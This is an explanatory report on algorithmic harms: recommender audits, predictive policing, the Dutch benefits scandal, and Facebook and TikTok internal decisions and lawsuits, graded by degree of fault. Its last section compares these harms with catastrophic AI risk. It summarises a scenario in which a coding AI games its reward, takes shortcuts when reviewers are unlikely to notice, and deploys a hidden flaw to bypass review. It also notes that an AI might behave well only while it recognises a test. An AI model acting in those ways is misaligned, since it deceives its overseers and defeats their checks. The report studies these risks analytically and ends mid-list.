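Many auditors of recommendation systems use test accounts, often called sock puppets, that watch videos according to a script. This lets the auditors control each account's viewing history and see how the recommendations change in response. In audits from 2020, early engagement with extremist or misleading videos on YouTube was linked to more harmful recommendations later. Such findings supported the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which a recommender leads ordinary viewers to more and more extreme material.

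Studies of real viewers have found little support for the claim that YouTube's recommendations systematically lead people to radical videos. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) analysed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube, and the researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch such videos. People's political viewing on YouTube tended to match what they read elsewhere on the web.

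In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records with surveys of 1,181 Americans. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. These people often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw or followed recommendations for extremist videos.

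The findings of the two kinds of audit are compatible. A test account can show that YouTube will recommend more of something to a viewer who keeps choosing it, while the browsing records show that few people make those choices. The records don't rule out harm to the few who do. Like Kalra's experiment in India, they can't show whether earlier recommendations shaped people's tastes.

More recent audits have followed accounts for longer and covered other kinds of harm. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (2026), Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak gave test accounts viewing histories in which 0, 25 or 50 percent of the videos were harmful, meaning that they involved physical harm, sexual harm, or hate and harassment. Each account then chose videos from YouTube's recommendations for 30 rounds. The researchers tested 18 combinations of starting history, page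 and treatment, with 1,000 accounts in each.

In one comparison, the harmful share of recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points, or 6 videos in every 1,000, over the 30 rounds when the researchers did not intervene. This is much less than the rabbit hole idea would suggest. When software moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list before the account chose, the harmful share of YouTube's own recommendations fell by 0.9 points. Replacing harmful videos with harmless ones worked less consistently. The effects were mostly on the homepage, and most of the overall reduction was in videos involving physical harm.

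The direction of the feedback depended on which videos the accounts watched. But a program chose those videos, and a distressed teenager might choose very differently.

TikTok may adapt to viewers faster than services that show longer videos, because people watch many short videos in a session and the app can learn from how long they stay on each. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) studied viewing histories donated by 347 users. It estimated that the app chose between a third and a half of the first thousand videos based on what it had learned about the user. The app presumably showed many of the others to find out what else the user might like.

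*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes 323 experiments in three states that used test accounts to look for political differences in recommendations. Accounts that had started by watching Republican videos received about 11.8 percent more recommendations matching their side than accounts that had started with Democratic ones. Differences in likes, views and other public measures of engagement did not explain the gap. The researchers could not tell whether it came from a deliberate choice, the behaviour of other users or something else in the system.

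*Dragged into the Rabbit Hole*, a 2025 Amnesty International investigation, found a much more worrying pattern of harmful content than the YouTube audit did. Researchers set up three TikTok accounts in France with a stated age of 13 and deliberately watched sad videos when they appeared. The feeds soon filled with videos about mental health, many of them depressing. Within an hour, two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Three accounts are enough to show that TikTok's safeguards could fail in this way, but too few to estimate how many real 13-year-olds have similar feeds.

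### What would have happened without the system

Test accounts can partly separate a recommender's effect from its users' own choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then watched what the person had actually watched next, while others used simple rules to choose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material, especially when the person they copied was a heavy partisan viewer.

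This suggests that people's own choices contributed more to partisan viewing than the recommender did, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. But the recommender had already influenced the viewing histories that the comparison starts from, so the comparison can't show what those people would have watched if they had never used YouTube.

ProPublica's counts compare COMPAS scores with later arrests. They don't show whom Broward County's judges would have jailed without the software, because the same defendant can't be judged both with and without a score. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that how an algorithm is judged depends on whether one compares it with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with an ideal. A score with unequal errors could still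 improve on the decisions judges would make alone, or it could make their decisions worse.

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a policy that disproportionately harms a group can be discriminatory even if nobody intended the harm. Evidence of a disparity can therefore be enough to require the organisation responsible to show that the policy pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Audits matter partly because a person who is refused a loan or held in jail usually can't see how the system treated everyone else.

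Auditors also need to know whether anyone acted on a prediction, and police forces seldom record this. In Elgin, PredPol made about 2,900 predictions over 29 months for Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex with 111 homes. During one predicted period, an officer arrested a resident's boyfriend in the car park for trespassing and possessing a weapon. The resident, who had three small children, later received an eviction notice, which she blamed on the arrest. This is a clear example of a prediction harming a family only if the prediction brought the officer to the car park. Elgin's deputy police chief said that it had not, and that officers were often at Buena Vista because of other police programmes.

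Reporters asked all 38 departments about arrests resulting from PredPol's forecasts, and none could identify one. This could mean that the forecasts rarely led to arrests, or that officers didn't record when a forecast had sent them to a location. In Los Angeles, the police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at the majority of predicted locations, although they sometimes stayed for over an hour. Defence lawyers can't easily identify these arrests either, because prosecutors may not know that software suggested the patrol.

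Police could make these audits far more informative by storing each forecast with a record of who saw it, where officers went and what they did there. British guidance tells forces to check whether their AI tools affect racial groups differently, but Jorgensen and colleagues report that forces rarely carry out or share these evaluations. As of 2025, UK police forces had published only two entries under the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms.

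## What inquiries, company documents and courts found about knowledge and fault

Official inquiries, internal documents and trials provide evidence of what the owners of these systems knew. In most of the best-documented cases, nobody seems to have intended harm, but several organisations kept running their systems after clear warnings.

### Degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for US criminal law, grades fault by state of mind, from negligence through recklessness and knowledge to purpose. The same grades work for harm from software, with innocent ignorance added below negligence.

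| Degree | State of mind | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People did not know of the flaw, and ordinary care would not have revealed it | Reasonable checks and no warnings |
| Negligence | People did not know of the risk but should have | Missing checks that a careful organisation would have made |
| Recklessness | People knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | A warning that reached them before they acted |
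| Accepted harm | People knew that harm was happening or nearly certain, and carried on for the sake of another goal | Knowledge of the harm, followed by a decision to continue |

Purpose is missing from the table because harm that someone wants is misuse.

An organisation can become more blameworthy without changing its software. Relying on a flawed forecast may be an honest mistake at first but reckless years later, after a warning. It also matters who received the warning, since an analyst may write a memo that no executive reads.

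The Chinese video platform whose bedtime reminders increased late-night use is a good example of ignorance, because nothing suggests that its staff expected this. The fault of the company whose hospital software treated spending as a measure of illness is harder to judge. The company confirmed the problem in its own data and helped researchers find a better measure. But unequal access to health care in the United States was already well known, so a critic could reasonably call the original choice negligent.

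### Records from unlawful policing

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions that used or developed predictive policing systems around the time that official investigations or court settlements were dealing with corrupt, biased or illegal policing. Richardson and colleagues call the records that such policing produces "dirty data". In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure to cut crime had led some supervisors to manipulate crime statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, and some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet quotas. Such practices leave out real crimes and add false ones, so no single correction would fix the records.

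In nine of the 13 jurisdictions, forecasting systems could have drawn on records from the period of unlawful policing. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy often made it difficult to show that the bad records had affected the forecasts. A force might have recorded thousands of unlawful stops but given its software only burglary records. The researchers also chose the jurisdictions because of the overlap, so nine out of 13 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

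The evidence about what police departments knew is better, because a department under a court order knows that officials have found its practices unlawful. In 2013, a federal judge ruled that New York's police had engaged in unconstitutional and racially biased practices for more than a decade. The department signed a contract for forecasting software in 2015. Neither the department nor the software company explained how it would deal with records affected by those practices, although the company said it would not use arrest data.

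This looks like negligence, because the public evidence shows that checks were missing. Showing recklessness would require evidence that someone ignored a warning about the forecasts themselves. The courts did little to prompt such checks. Settlements typically require police to change their practices, but Richardson and colleagues found that these agreements say little or nothing about the records the old practices produced.

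The Los Angeles case may be closer to ignorance. The city's police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the mistake came to light only in 2015, after the department had started working with PredPol. There is no evidence on whether the software used those records. If it did, PredPol could argue that the police had not noticed the mistake either. But Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that any forecasting company independently checked the records it received.

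### Chicago's list

Chicago provides much stronger evidence that a forecast used bad records. Its Strategic Subject List, the person-based forecast that ran from 2012 to 2019, scored people on eight facts:

- how many times someone had shot them;
- how many times they had been victims of aggravated battery or assault;
- their age at their latest arrest;
- their prior arrests for unlawful use of a weapon;
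- their prior arrests for violent offences;
- their prior arrests for drugs;
- gang affiliation;
- the trend in their criminal activity, which the police did not define.

Half of these depend directly on arrests, whether or not the arrests led to convictions. During the same years, the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois found that many of the department's street stops were unlawful and that officers disproportionately stopped Black residents. The US Justice Department, which reviewed records from 2011 to 2016, described officers' false reports, some of which led to wrongful arrests and convictions.

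The data made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people, including 56 percent of the city's Black men under 30. More than a third of those people had never been arrested or been a victim of a crime, and almost 70 percent of that group had a high-risk score. These high scores are hard to explain from the published inputs.

Chicago's police said they used the list to offer people social services, but their directive instructed officers to seek the "highest possible charges" against people who had received a warning visit and were later arrested. A RAND evaluation published in 2016 found that most officers had no guidance on what to do with the list. In the following year, people on it were 50 percent more likely than similar people to have at least one recorded street stop. The list did not reduce gun violence.

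Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed the programme in January 2020, two months after the police had ended it. It criticised the unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the scores, and said people may have suffered consequences for arrests that had not led to convictions.

The department was probably negligent when it started the list, because it did not need an outside review to know that an arrest is not a conviction. By 2017 it had received RAND's evaluation and the Justice Department's findings. It still signed a contract that year with a university laboratory to develop further strategies using the list, which is good evidence of recklessness. The police could reply that shootings had risen sharply and that a risk taken to save lives may be justified. That defence is weaker because RAND found no sign that the list saved lives, although RAND tested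 an early version.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and choose which ones staff should check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The financial harm came after a check, when parents who had made small mistakes, or could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs, often had to repay the whole benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

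In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as tax officials. The government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority had already found in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

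The model and the repayment policy involve different degrees of fault. Officials wanted the model to predict incorrect applications, and nationality may have seemed relevant because foreign applicants need a residence permit to qualify. A careful organisation would have used whether applicants had a permit instead, so including nationality was at least negligent.

The repayment policy is closer to accepted harm. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of families and should compensate them. The national ombudsman also criticised the treatment of those families that year. The administration did not follow Palmen's advice, and the government began compensating parents only after a public scandal. Many officials believed the law required full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court agreed with them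 until October 2019. These officials could therefore have known families were suffering without believing their own actions were wrong.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook began giving more weight in its ranking to a post's potential to start what it called meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site, which is some evidence that the company's aim was not simply to increase use.

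In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. In Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, a significant comment counted as much as 30 likes. The company's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares. Some parties in Europe had told Facebook that the new ranking pushed them towards more negative messages.

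Facebook staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the model predicted people would reshare in long chains. The company did this for political and health posts in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it significantly reduced the interaction measure.

Facebook was probably ignorant or negligent when it launched the formula. Its response to the later warnings looks more like recklessness, because senior people knew of a serious risk and limited the remedy to protect a metric. Calling it accepted harm would require better evidence that the harm was real. The 2020 experiment that limited reshared posts detected no effect on political attitudes, but it could not test the main worry of Facebook's own researchers, that parties and publishers would change what they posted for everyone.

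### TikTok's control group

Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, describes a confidential 2023 TikTok document, which Bloomberg had revealed earlier that month, about a safeguard meant to break up echo chambers of harmful videos. TikTok switched the safeguard off for 10 percent of its US users, about 15 million people, to use them as a control group. The document calls the decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU ...".

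Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, was randomly selected for the control group on 25 January 2022 and died by suicide the following month. Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published a letter to TikTok from two senators with details from the company's own review. In the last two weeks of his life, Nasca viewed 7,563 videos, about 540 a day. Of those videos, 73 percent had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10 percent violated TikTok's policies.

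TikTok can point out that control groups are normal. Without one, it would have struggled to learn whether the safeguard worked, and safeguards can backfire, as the bedtime reminders did. Responding to a lawsuit by New York State, the company confirmed that some users keep "the original experience" during tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

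Medical researchers also withhold treatments from control groups, but they normally need consent, an ethics review and rules for stopping a trial early. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of potentially harmful videos. According to the senators, TikTok did not disclose that it was withholding this protection from some users, including minors. Its stated interest in daily active users suggests it wanted to know how much the safeguard would hurt its business, as well as whether it protected anyone.

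The evidence supports a conclusion of recklessness. TikTok had built the safeguard because it thought seeing such videos repeatedly could be harmful, and senators had questioned the company about this danger in October 2021. A conclusion of accepted harm would require evidence that the people running the test saw that users in the control group were being harmed and continued anyway. The senators have asked for the full results, which would help settle which conclusion is right.

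One death isn't enough to show what difference the safeguard would have made. At the general US rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, around 2,000 of any 15 million people would die by suicide each year. A higher rate in the control group than among other users would be much stronger evidence, and random selection would make that comparison unusually reliable. But Chase Nasca's viewing history shows that TikTok's system could recommend thousands of distressing videos to a teenager in two weeks.

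New York alleges that in other tests, TikTok gave non-working versions of safety tools to thousands of users who had tried to turn them on (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). One of the tools was supposed to reset a user's recommendations. If the allegation is true, TikTok deceived people who had asked for protection, which is harder to defend than delaying a feature users didn't know about.

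Earlier documents concern a tool that prompted users after 60 minutes, which TikTok promoted as a remedy for excessive use. They became public because Kentucky's attorney general redacted a lawsuit so badly that reporters could copy the hidden text, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). Michigan Public (2024) reports that in TikTok's tests the tool cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of little more than 1 percent. A project manager described the tool's real goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". That may have been one employee's opinion, but TikTok knew from its tests how little the tool did.

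### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

Most civil claims over unintended harm rely on negligence. The person suing has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed in that duty and thereby caused them harm. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a formula for the failure in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard would cost a platform $1 per user, and without it one user in 100,000 would suffer a harm worth $1 million. The expected loss is $10 per user, so the platform should adopt the safeguard. Juries seldom do such sums, and simply decide what a reasonably careful company would have done.

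On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent for designing their platforms to addict child users, according to EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age and argued that the companies had failed to warn of the risks. Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70 percent and YouTube's 30 percent, according to Techeconomy, which describes the verdict as the first among more than 1,600 related lawsuits.

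The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression and fraud. For punitive damages, California law defines malice more broadly than a wish to do harm. It includes "despicable" conduct carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. The jury therefore did not have to believe that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted K.G.M. to become ill. Conscious disregard corresponds to recklessness or accepted harm. Fraud does involve intent, but a company can intend to hide an important fact, such as a risk, without wanting anyone to suffer from it.

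On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, finding ample evidence for both it and the punitive damages (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). The companies had relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Kuhl held that the law does not cover a company's own design choices and noted that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026).

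That ruling matters for ranking algorithms because it treats at least some choices about how to present posts as the company's own conduct. But K.G.M.'s lawyers also blamed endless scrolling, beauty filters and notifications, so the verdict does not show that an engagement objective alone caused her illness.

Both companies appealed in July. Meta is challenging the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

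A New Mexico jury found against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In its 2023 lawsuit, the state accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual predators and misleading the public about children's safety. The case is therefore more informative about what Meta told the public than about the effects of ranking posts by engagement.

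### Does the science support the addiction claims?

Critics of the Los Angeles verdict can point out that neither of the main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis lists social media addiction, although the World Health Organization's manual includes gaming disorder. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. The later trial by Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but it studied adults and did not test whether people can become addicted.

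K.G.M. had to show that the companies' negligence more likely than not contributed substantially to her own illness, which is a narrower question than whether social media harms young people in general. Even if the average effect is near zero, a few people could be severely harmed. But if severe harm is rare, it is hard to know whether an app or something else in a particular person's life caused their illness. Jurors heard seven weeks of testimony, according to *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* by The Lanier Law Firm, which represented K.G.M., but they could not observe how she would have fared without Instagram.

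The verdict is therefore better evidence about what the companies knew than about how often feeds make people ill. Jurors can judge from memos and testimony whether executives ignored a risk, but estimating how many teenagers are harmed requires research on teenagers, ideally including experiments.

### Settlements

Meta settled with nearly every US state on 26 August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland. *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) reports that the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, though *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) gives a lower figure. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day, and Meta would disable features such as "like" counts. The agreement still needed court approval when it was announced. Florida stayed out because its attorney general considered the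 terms too lenient.

A settlement is weak evidence of fault, since a company may pay to avoid the risk and expense of a trial. A more revealing term of Meta's settlement, reported by Claims Journal, makes $5.3 billion of the payment depend on whether TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, commit to similar changes and make comparable contributions. Meta presumably fears losing young users to rivals that keep the features it gives up. If so, competition could push a company to keep a design it knows to be risky.

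TikTok agreed in September to pay up to $300 million to settle a similar case in Alabama, while other states' cases against it continued. In October, jury selection began in a trial of Meta and Snap, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

### Suspicious driving patterns

In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using licence plate cameras across the country to track drivers. An algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination and route look suspicious. Agents may then alert local police, who stop the car for an offence such as speeding or a missed turn signal and question the driver. The Supreme Court has allowed such stops since 1996, as long as the driver broke a traffic rule.

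If agents are looking for smugglers, an innocent driver flagged for an unusual route is a false positive. The harm to that driver is accepted harm, because agents must know that some flagged drivers will be innocent. The programme comes close to misuse because someone chose to conceal the algorithm, so a driver who thinks the stop was about a turn signal can't challenge it. Still, hiding a method from smugglers is different from wanting to harm innocent people. The programme would become misuse if agents used the flags as an excuse to harass or search people they had no real reason to suspect. Deciding which is happening would require records of the flags, including how many led to evidence of a crime.

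### Discrimination without intent

Negligence cases usually concern injury to particular people, while disparate impact law covers practices that disproportionately harm a group, whatever the motive. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A worker first shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect, and the employer must then show that it is job-related and necessary. The worker can still win by identifying a less harmful practice that would serve the employer as well.

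In their study of the hospital software, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a different label reduced the disparity. A finding like this could serve as evidence for that last step, but a court would still have to decide whether the new label met the hospital's needs.

People who object to a police forecast have a harder task in the United States, where they must prove that officials intended to discriminate to win under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court established this in 1976, in a case about a test for police recruits. The Civil Rights Act also forbids discrimination by police forces that receive federal money, but since 2001 private individuals have not been able to sue under that part of the Act over disparate impact alone, which left enforcement to federal agencies. President Trump told the agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, and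 in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules under that part of the Act.

As a result, federal law offers residents little help against a feedback loop like the one in the urn model. Some states offer more help, such as Illinois, which lets people sue public bodies over disparate impact.

### The EU's ban on some crime predictions

The European Union's AI Act bans some crime predictions without requiring proof of negligence, intent or harm. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling (automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone) or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

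The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". A list like Chicago's would probably be illegal if officers acted on the score alone. A police force might try to avoid the ban by having an officer review each score, but under the Act's wording the officer would also need facts linking the person to a crime. Without that requirement, the officer could approve scores with little scrutiny. Forecasts of places generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals, so it would not have prohibited the Dutch police's map of 125-metre squares.

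## How these harms differ from catastrophic AI accidents

A skewed crime forecast and an AI system that escaped human control would both cause harm that nobody wanted. Some writers on AI risk treat them as versions of the same problem, while others treat them as strictly separate. Here, a catastrophic accident means an unintended AI failure on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, and none has happened so far.

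### What counts as an accident

One of the most cited lists of safety problems comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They say an accident happens when designers have a task in mind and the system they build for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". They describe three ways this can come about:

- The designers choose the wrong objective, so the system would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.
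- The designers can recognise good results, but checking costs too much to do often, so the system extrapolates badly from a few checks.
- The objective is right, but the training data are too few or poorly chosen, or the model is too simple.

This definition covers both recommendation systems and predictive policing. A feed that ranks by engagement has the wrong objective, a burglary forecast built on patchy reports has poor data, and a forecast of drug arrests has both faults.

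Amodei and colleagues list fairness as a separate concern from accidents, and say that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential for harm. That fits a crime map that officers can ignore, as they apparently did in Plainfield. It fits a feed less well, because nobody reviews the order of the posts before they appear and users can't see what the feed left out.

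Requiring an accident to be "unexpected" is also a problem. Once Facebook's researchers had warned that the 2018 ranking rewarded outrage, further outrage was expected. It therefore no longer counted as an accident under this definition, even though the ranking formula had not changed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the 2016 list with real failures. In one of these, a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson, which was supposed to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented it from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and published studies. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines after a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. No doctor trusted Watson enough to use it on a patient before the project ended.

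Raji and Dobbe also examined the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list pays too little attention to institutions and power, and assumes too readily that designers mean well.

### Structure as a third perspective

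Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) use the same crash in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to argue that misuse and accident are not enough as categories of AI risk. The car had detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. Better engineers might have helped, but they would still have been under pressure to make the car look good.

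Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective on risk. Someone taking this perspective asks whether changing one person's or company's behaviour would have made much difference. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

One view is that algorithmic bias is accidental and that single companies or countries can deal with it. That seems right for predictive policing, since one police force can correct its own records. Recommendation feeds are harder to judge, because a company that changes its feed alone may lose users to its rivals. Meta seemed to fear this when it settled with the states.

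*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns against treating structural risk as a category separate from accidents and misuse. Incentives contribute to both, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. A later comment on the essay suggests asking instead how much malice, incompetence and incentives each contributed.

David Krueger, who had earlier simulated recommenders that change their users' interests, wants people to stop dividing risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues roughly as follows ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects):

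1. Without regulation, companies will release AI without properly accounting for the harm it could do to others.
2. Calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which excuses people who should have known better.
3. Calling it misuse suggests that they wanted the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world.
4. Most people are somewhat selfish, however, and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

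Several readers disagreed about what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, pointed out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, noted that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep some term for disasters that an AI's operators did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI catastrophe is about villains.

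Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to presenting accident and misuse as the only two options. Krueger is right on that narrower point, since the Facebook and TikTok documents suggest recklessness, which is neither innocent nor malicious. But calling a harm an "accident" need not excuse anyone if we treat intent and fault as separate questions.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide risks according to which remedies might work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Their four areas can overlap:

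- *Misuse*: a user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: many people, organisations or systems interact to cause harm, and changing one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. An AI counts as knowing the reason for its output if that reason is present anywhere in the system or its training, even if the AI can't state it. Shah and colleagues therefore count software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups as an example of misalignment. As an example of a mistake, they describe an AI that jokes about death with a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

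By this definition, a forecast trained on skewed arrest records appears to be misaligned, because the fault is in its training data. Whether a feed is misaligned depends on what its owner wanted. The table applies each scheme to our two cases.

| Scheme | Police forecast trained on skewed records | Feed that maximises engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident caused by poor data | Accident caused by a wrong objective, as long as the harm is unexpected |
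| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Accident if one company could fix it; largely structural if competition would undo the fix |
| Krueger | Probably negligence encouraged by bad incentives | Probably negligence or recklessness encouraged by bad incentives |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Misalignment if the company wanted to benefit users; otherwise perhaps structural |

Someone who says that misaligned AI already exists may mean only that biased software exists, which few people would dispute. The dispute is over whether AI will pursue unwanted goals in ways that people can't stop.

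### Side by side

Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI has a long-term goal that people don't want, knows this, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. Their example is a programming system that is rewarded whenever developers deploy one of its code changes. The system learns to aim for deployment instead of good code. It takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice, and the developers come to trust it and give it more permissions. It then deploys a change containing a hidden flaw that lets it bypass review.

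For this scenario to happen, the reward must be open to gaming, and the system must learn a long-term goal that nobody intended and be able to plan. In 2025, Shah and colleagues considered gaming very common and planning ability very likely to arise. They rated unintended long-term goals anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and had not yet seen any arise in this way.

| | Police forecasts and feeds | Catastrophic accident |
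|---|---|---|
| Cause | Skewed records or a flawed objective | Often a flawed objective or training process, combined with great capability |
| Planning and resistance | Little planning and no resistance to correction | The AI may plan, hide its aims and resist correction |
| Speed | Months or years of repeated decisions | Possibly hours, possibly decades |
| Scale | From one neighbourhood to a billion users | Most or all of humanity |
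| Who bears it | Mainly heavily policed residents, vulnerable users and people whom posts target | Everyone, including the developers |
| Reversibility | Society can recover, though some victims can't | Little or no chance of recovery |
| How people notice | Audits, experiments, complaints and leaks | Tests and monitoring beforehand, if they work |
| Remedies | Better data, new objectives, bans and liability | Better training, limits on access, monitoring and not deploying |

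The two columns are most alike in their causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that accidental catastrophe does not require a malfunction, since a system can do its assigned task well and still produce consequences its designers tried to avoid. A feed that predicts replies perfectly can also produce such consequences.

Shah and colleagues think a mistake alone would seldom cause severe harm, because safety engineers already guard against human mistakes and few settings allow a handful of innocent actions to do enormous damage. They make exceptions for military uses and for AI research that leads to a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger.

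A catastrophic AI accident would harm the developers too, whereas people who sell crime forecasts rarely live in the areas those forecasts cover. That gives AI developers a reason for caution, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose releasing a system would earn a company's founder $10 billion but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. A selfish founder might accept that personal risk. Among the world's other 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be 8 million. This invented example shows how Krueger's argument can work without anyone wanting a disaster.

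A society can recover from these harms even when a victim cannot. The Dutch police turned off their forecasting system and carried on policing. Nobody can give a wrongly jailed person the lost months back, but courts, engineers and voters can learn from the case, much as car makers learn from crashes and issue recalls. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to severe risks because developers have to decide how to prevent such harms before seeing them happen.

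Crime forecasting software produces the same map whether or not an auditor is watching, but a capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A good result could mean that the AI is safe or that it noticed the test. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a second line of defence that treats the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI follow people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale in policing. If the former deputies in Pasco County were right about their leaders' aims, a forecast that served those aims perfectly would have made the harassment more efficient.

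### Are recommenders an early case of misaligned AI?

The argument for treating feeds as a small preview of catastrophe has five premises:

1. A feed pursues a measurable proxy that differs from what people value.
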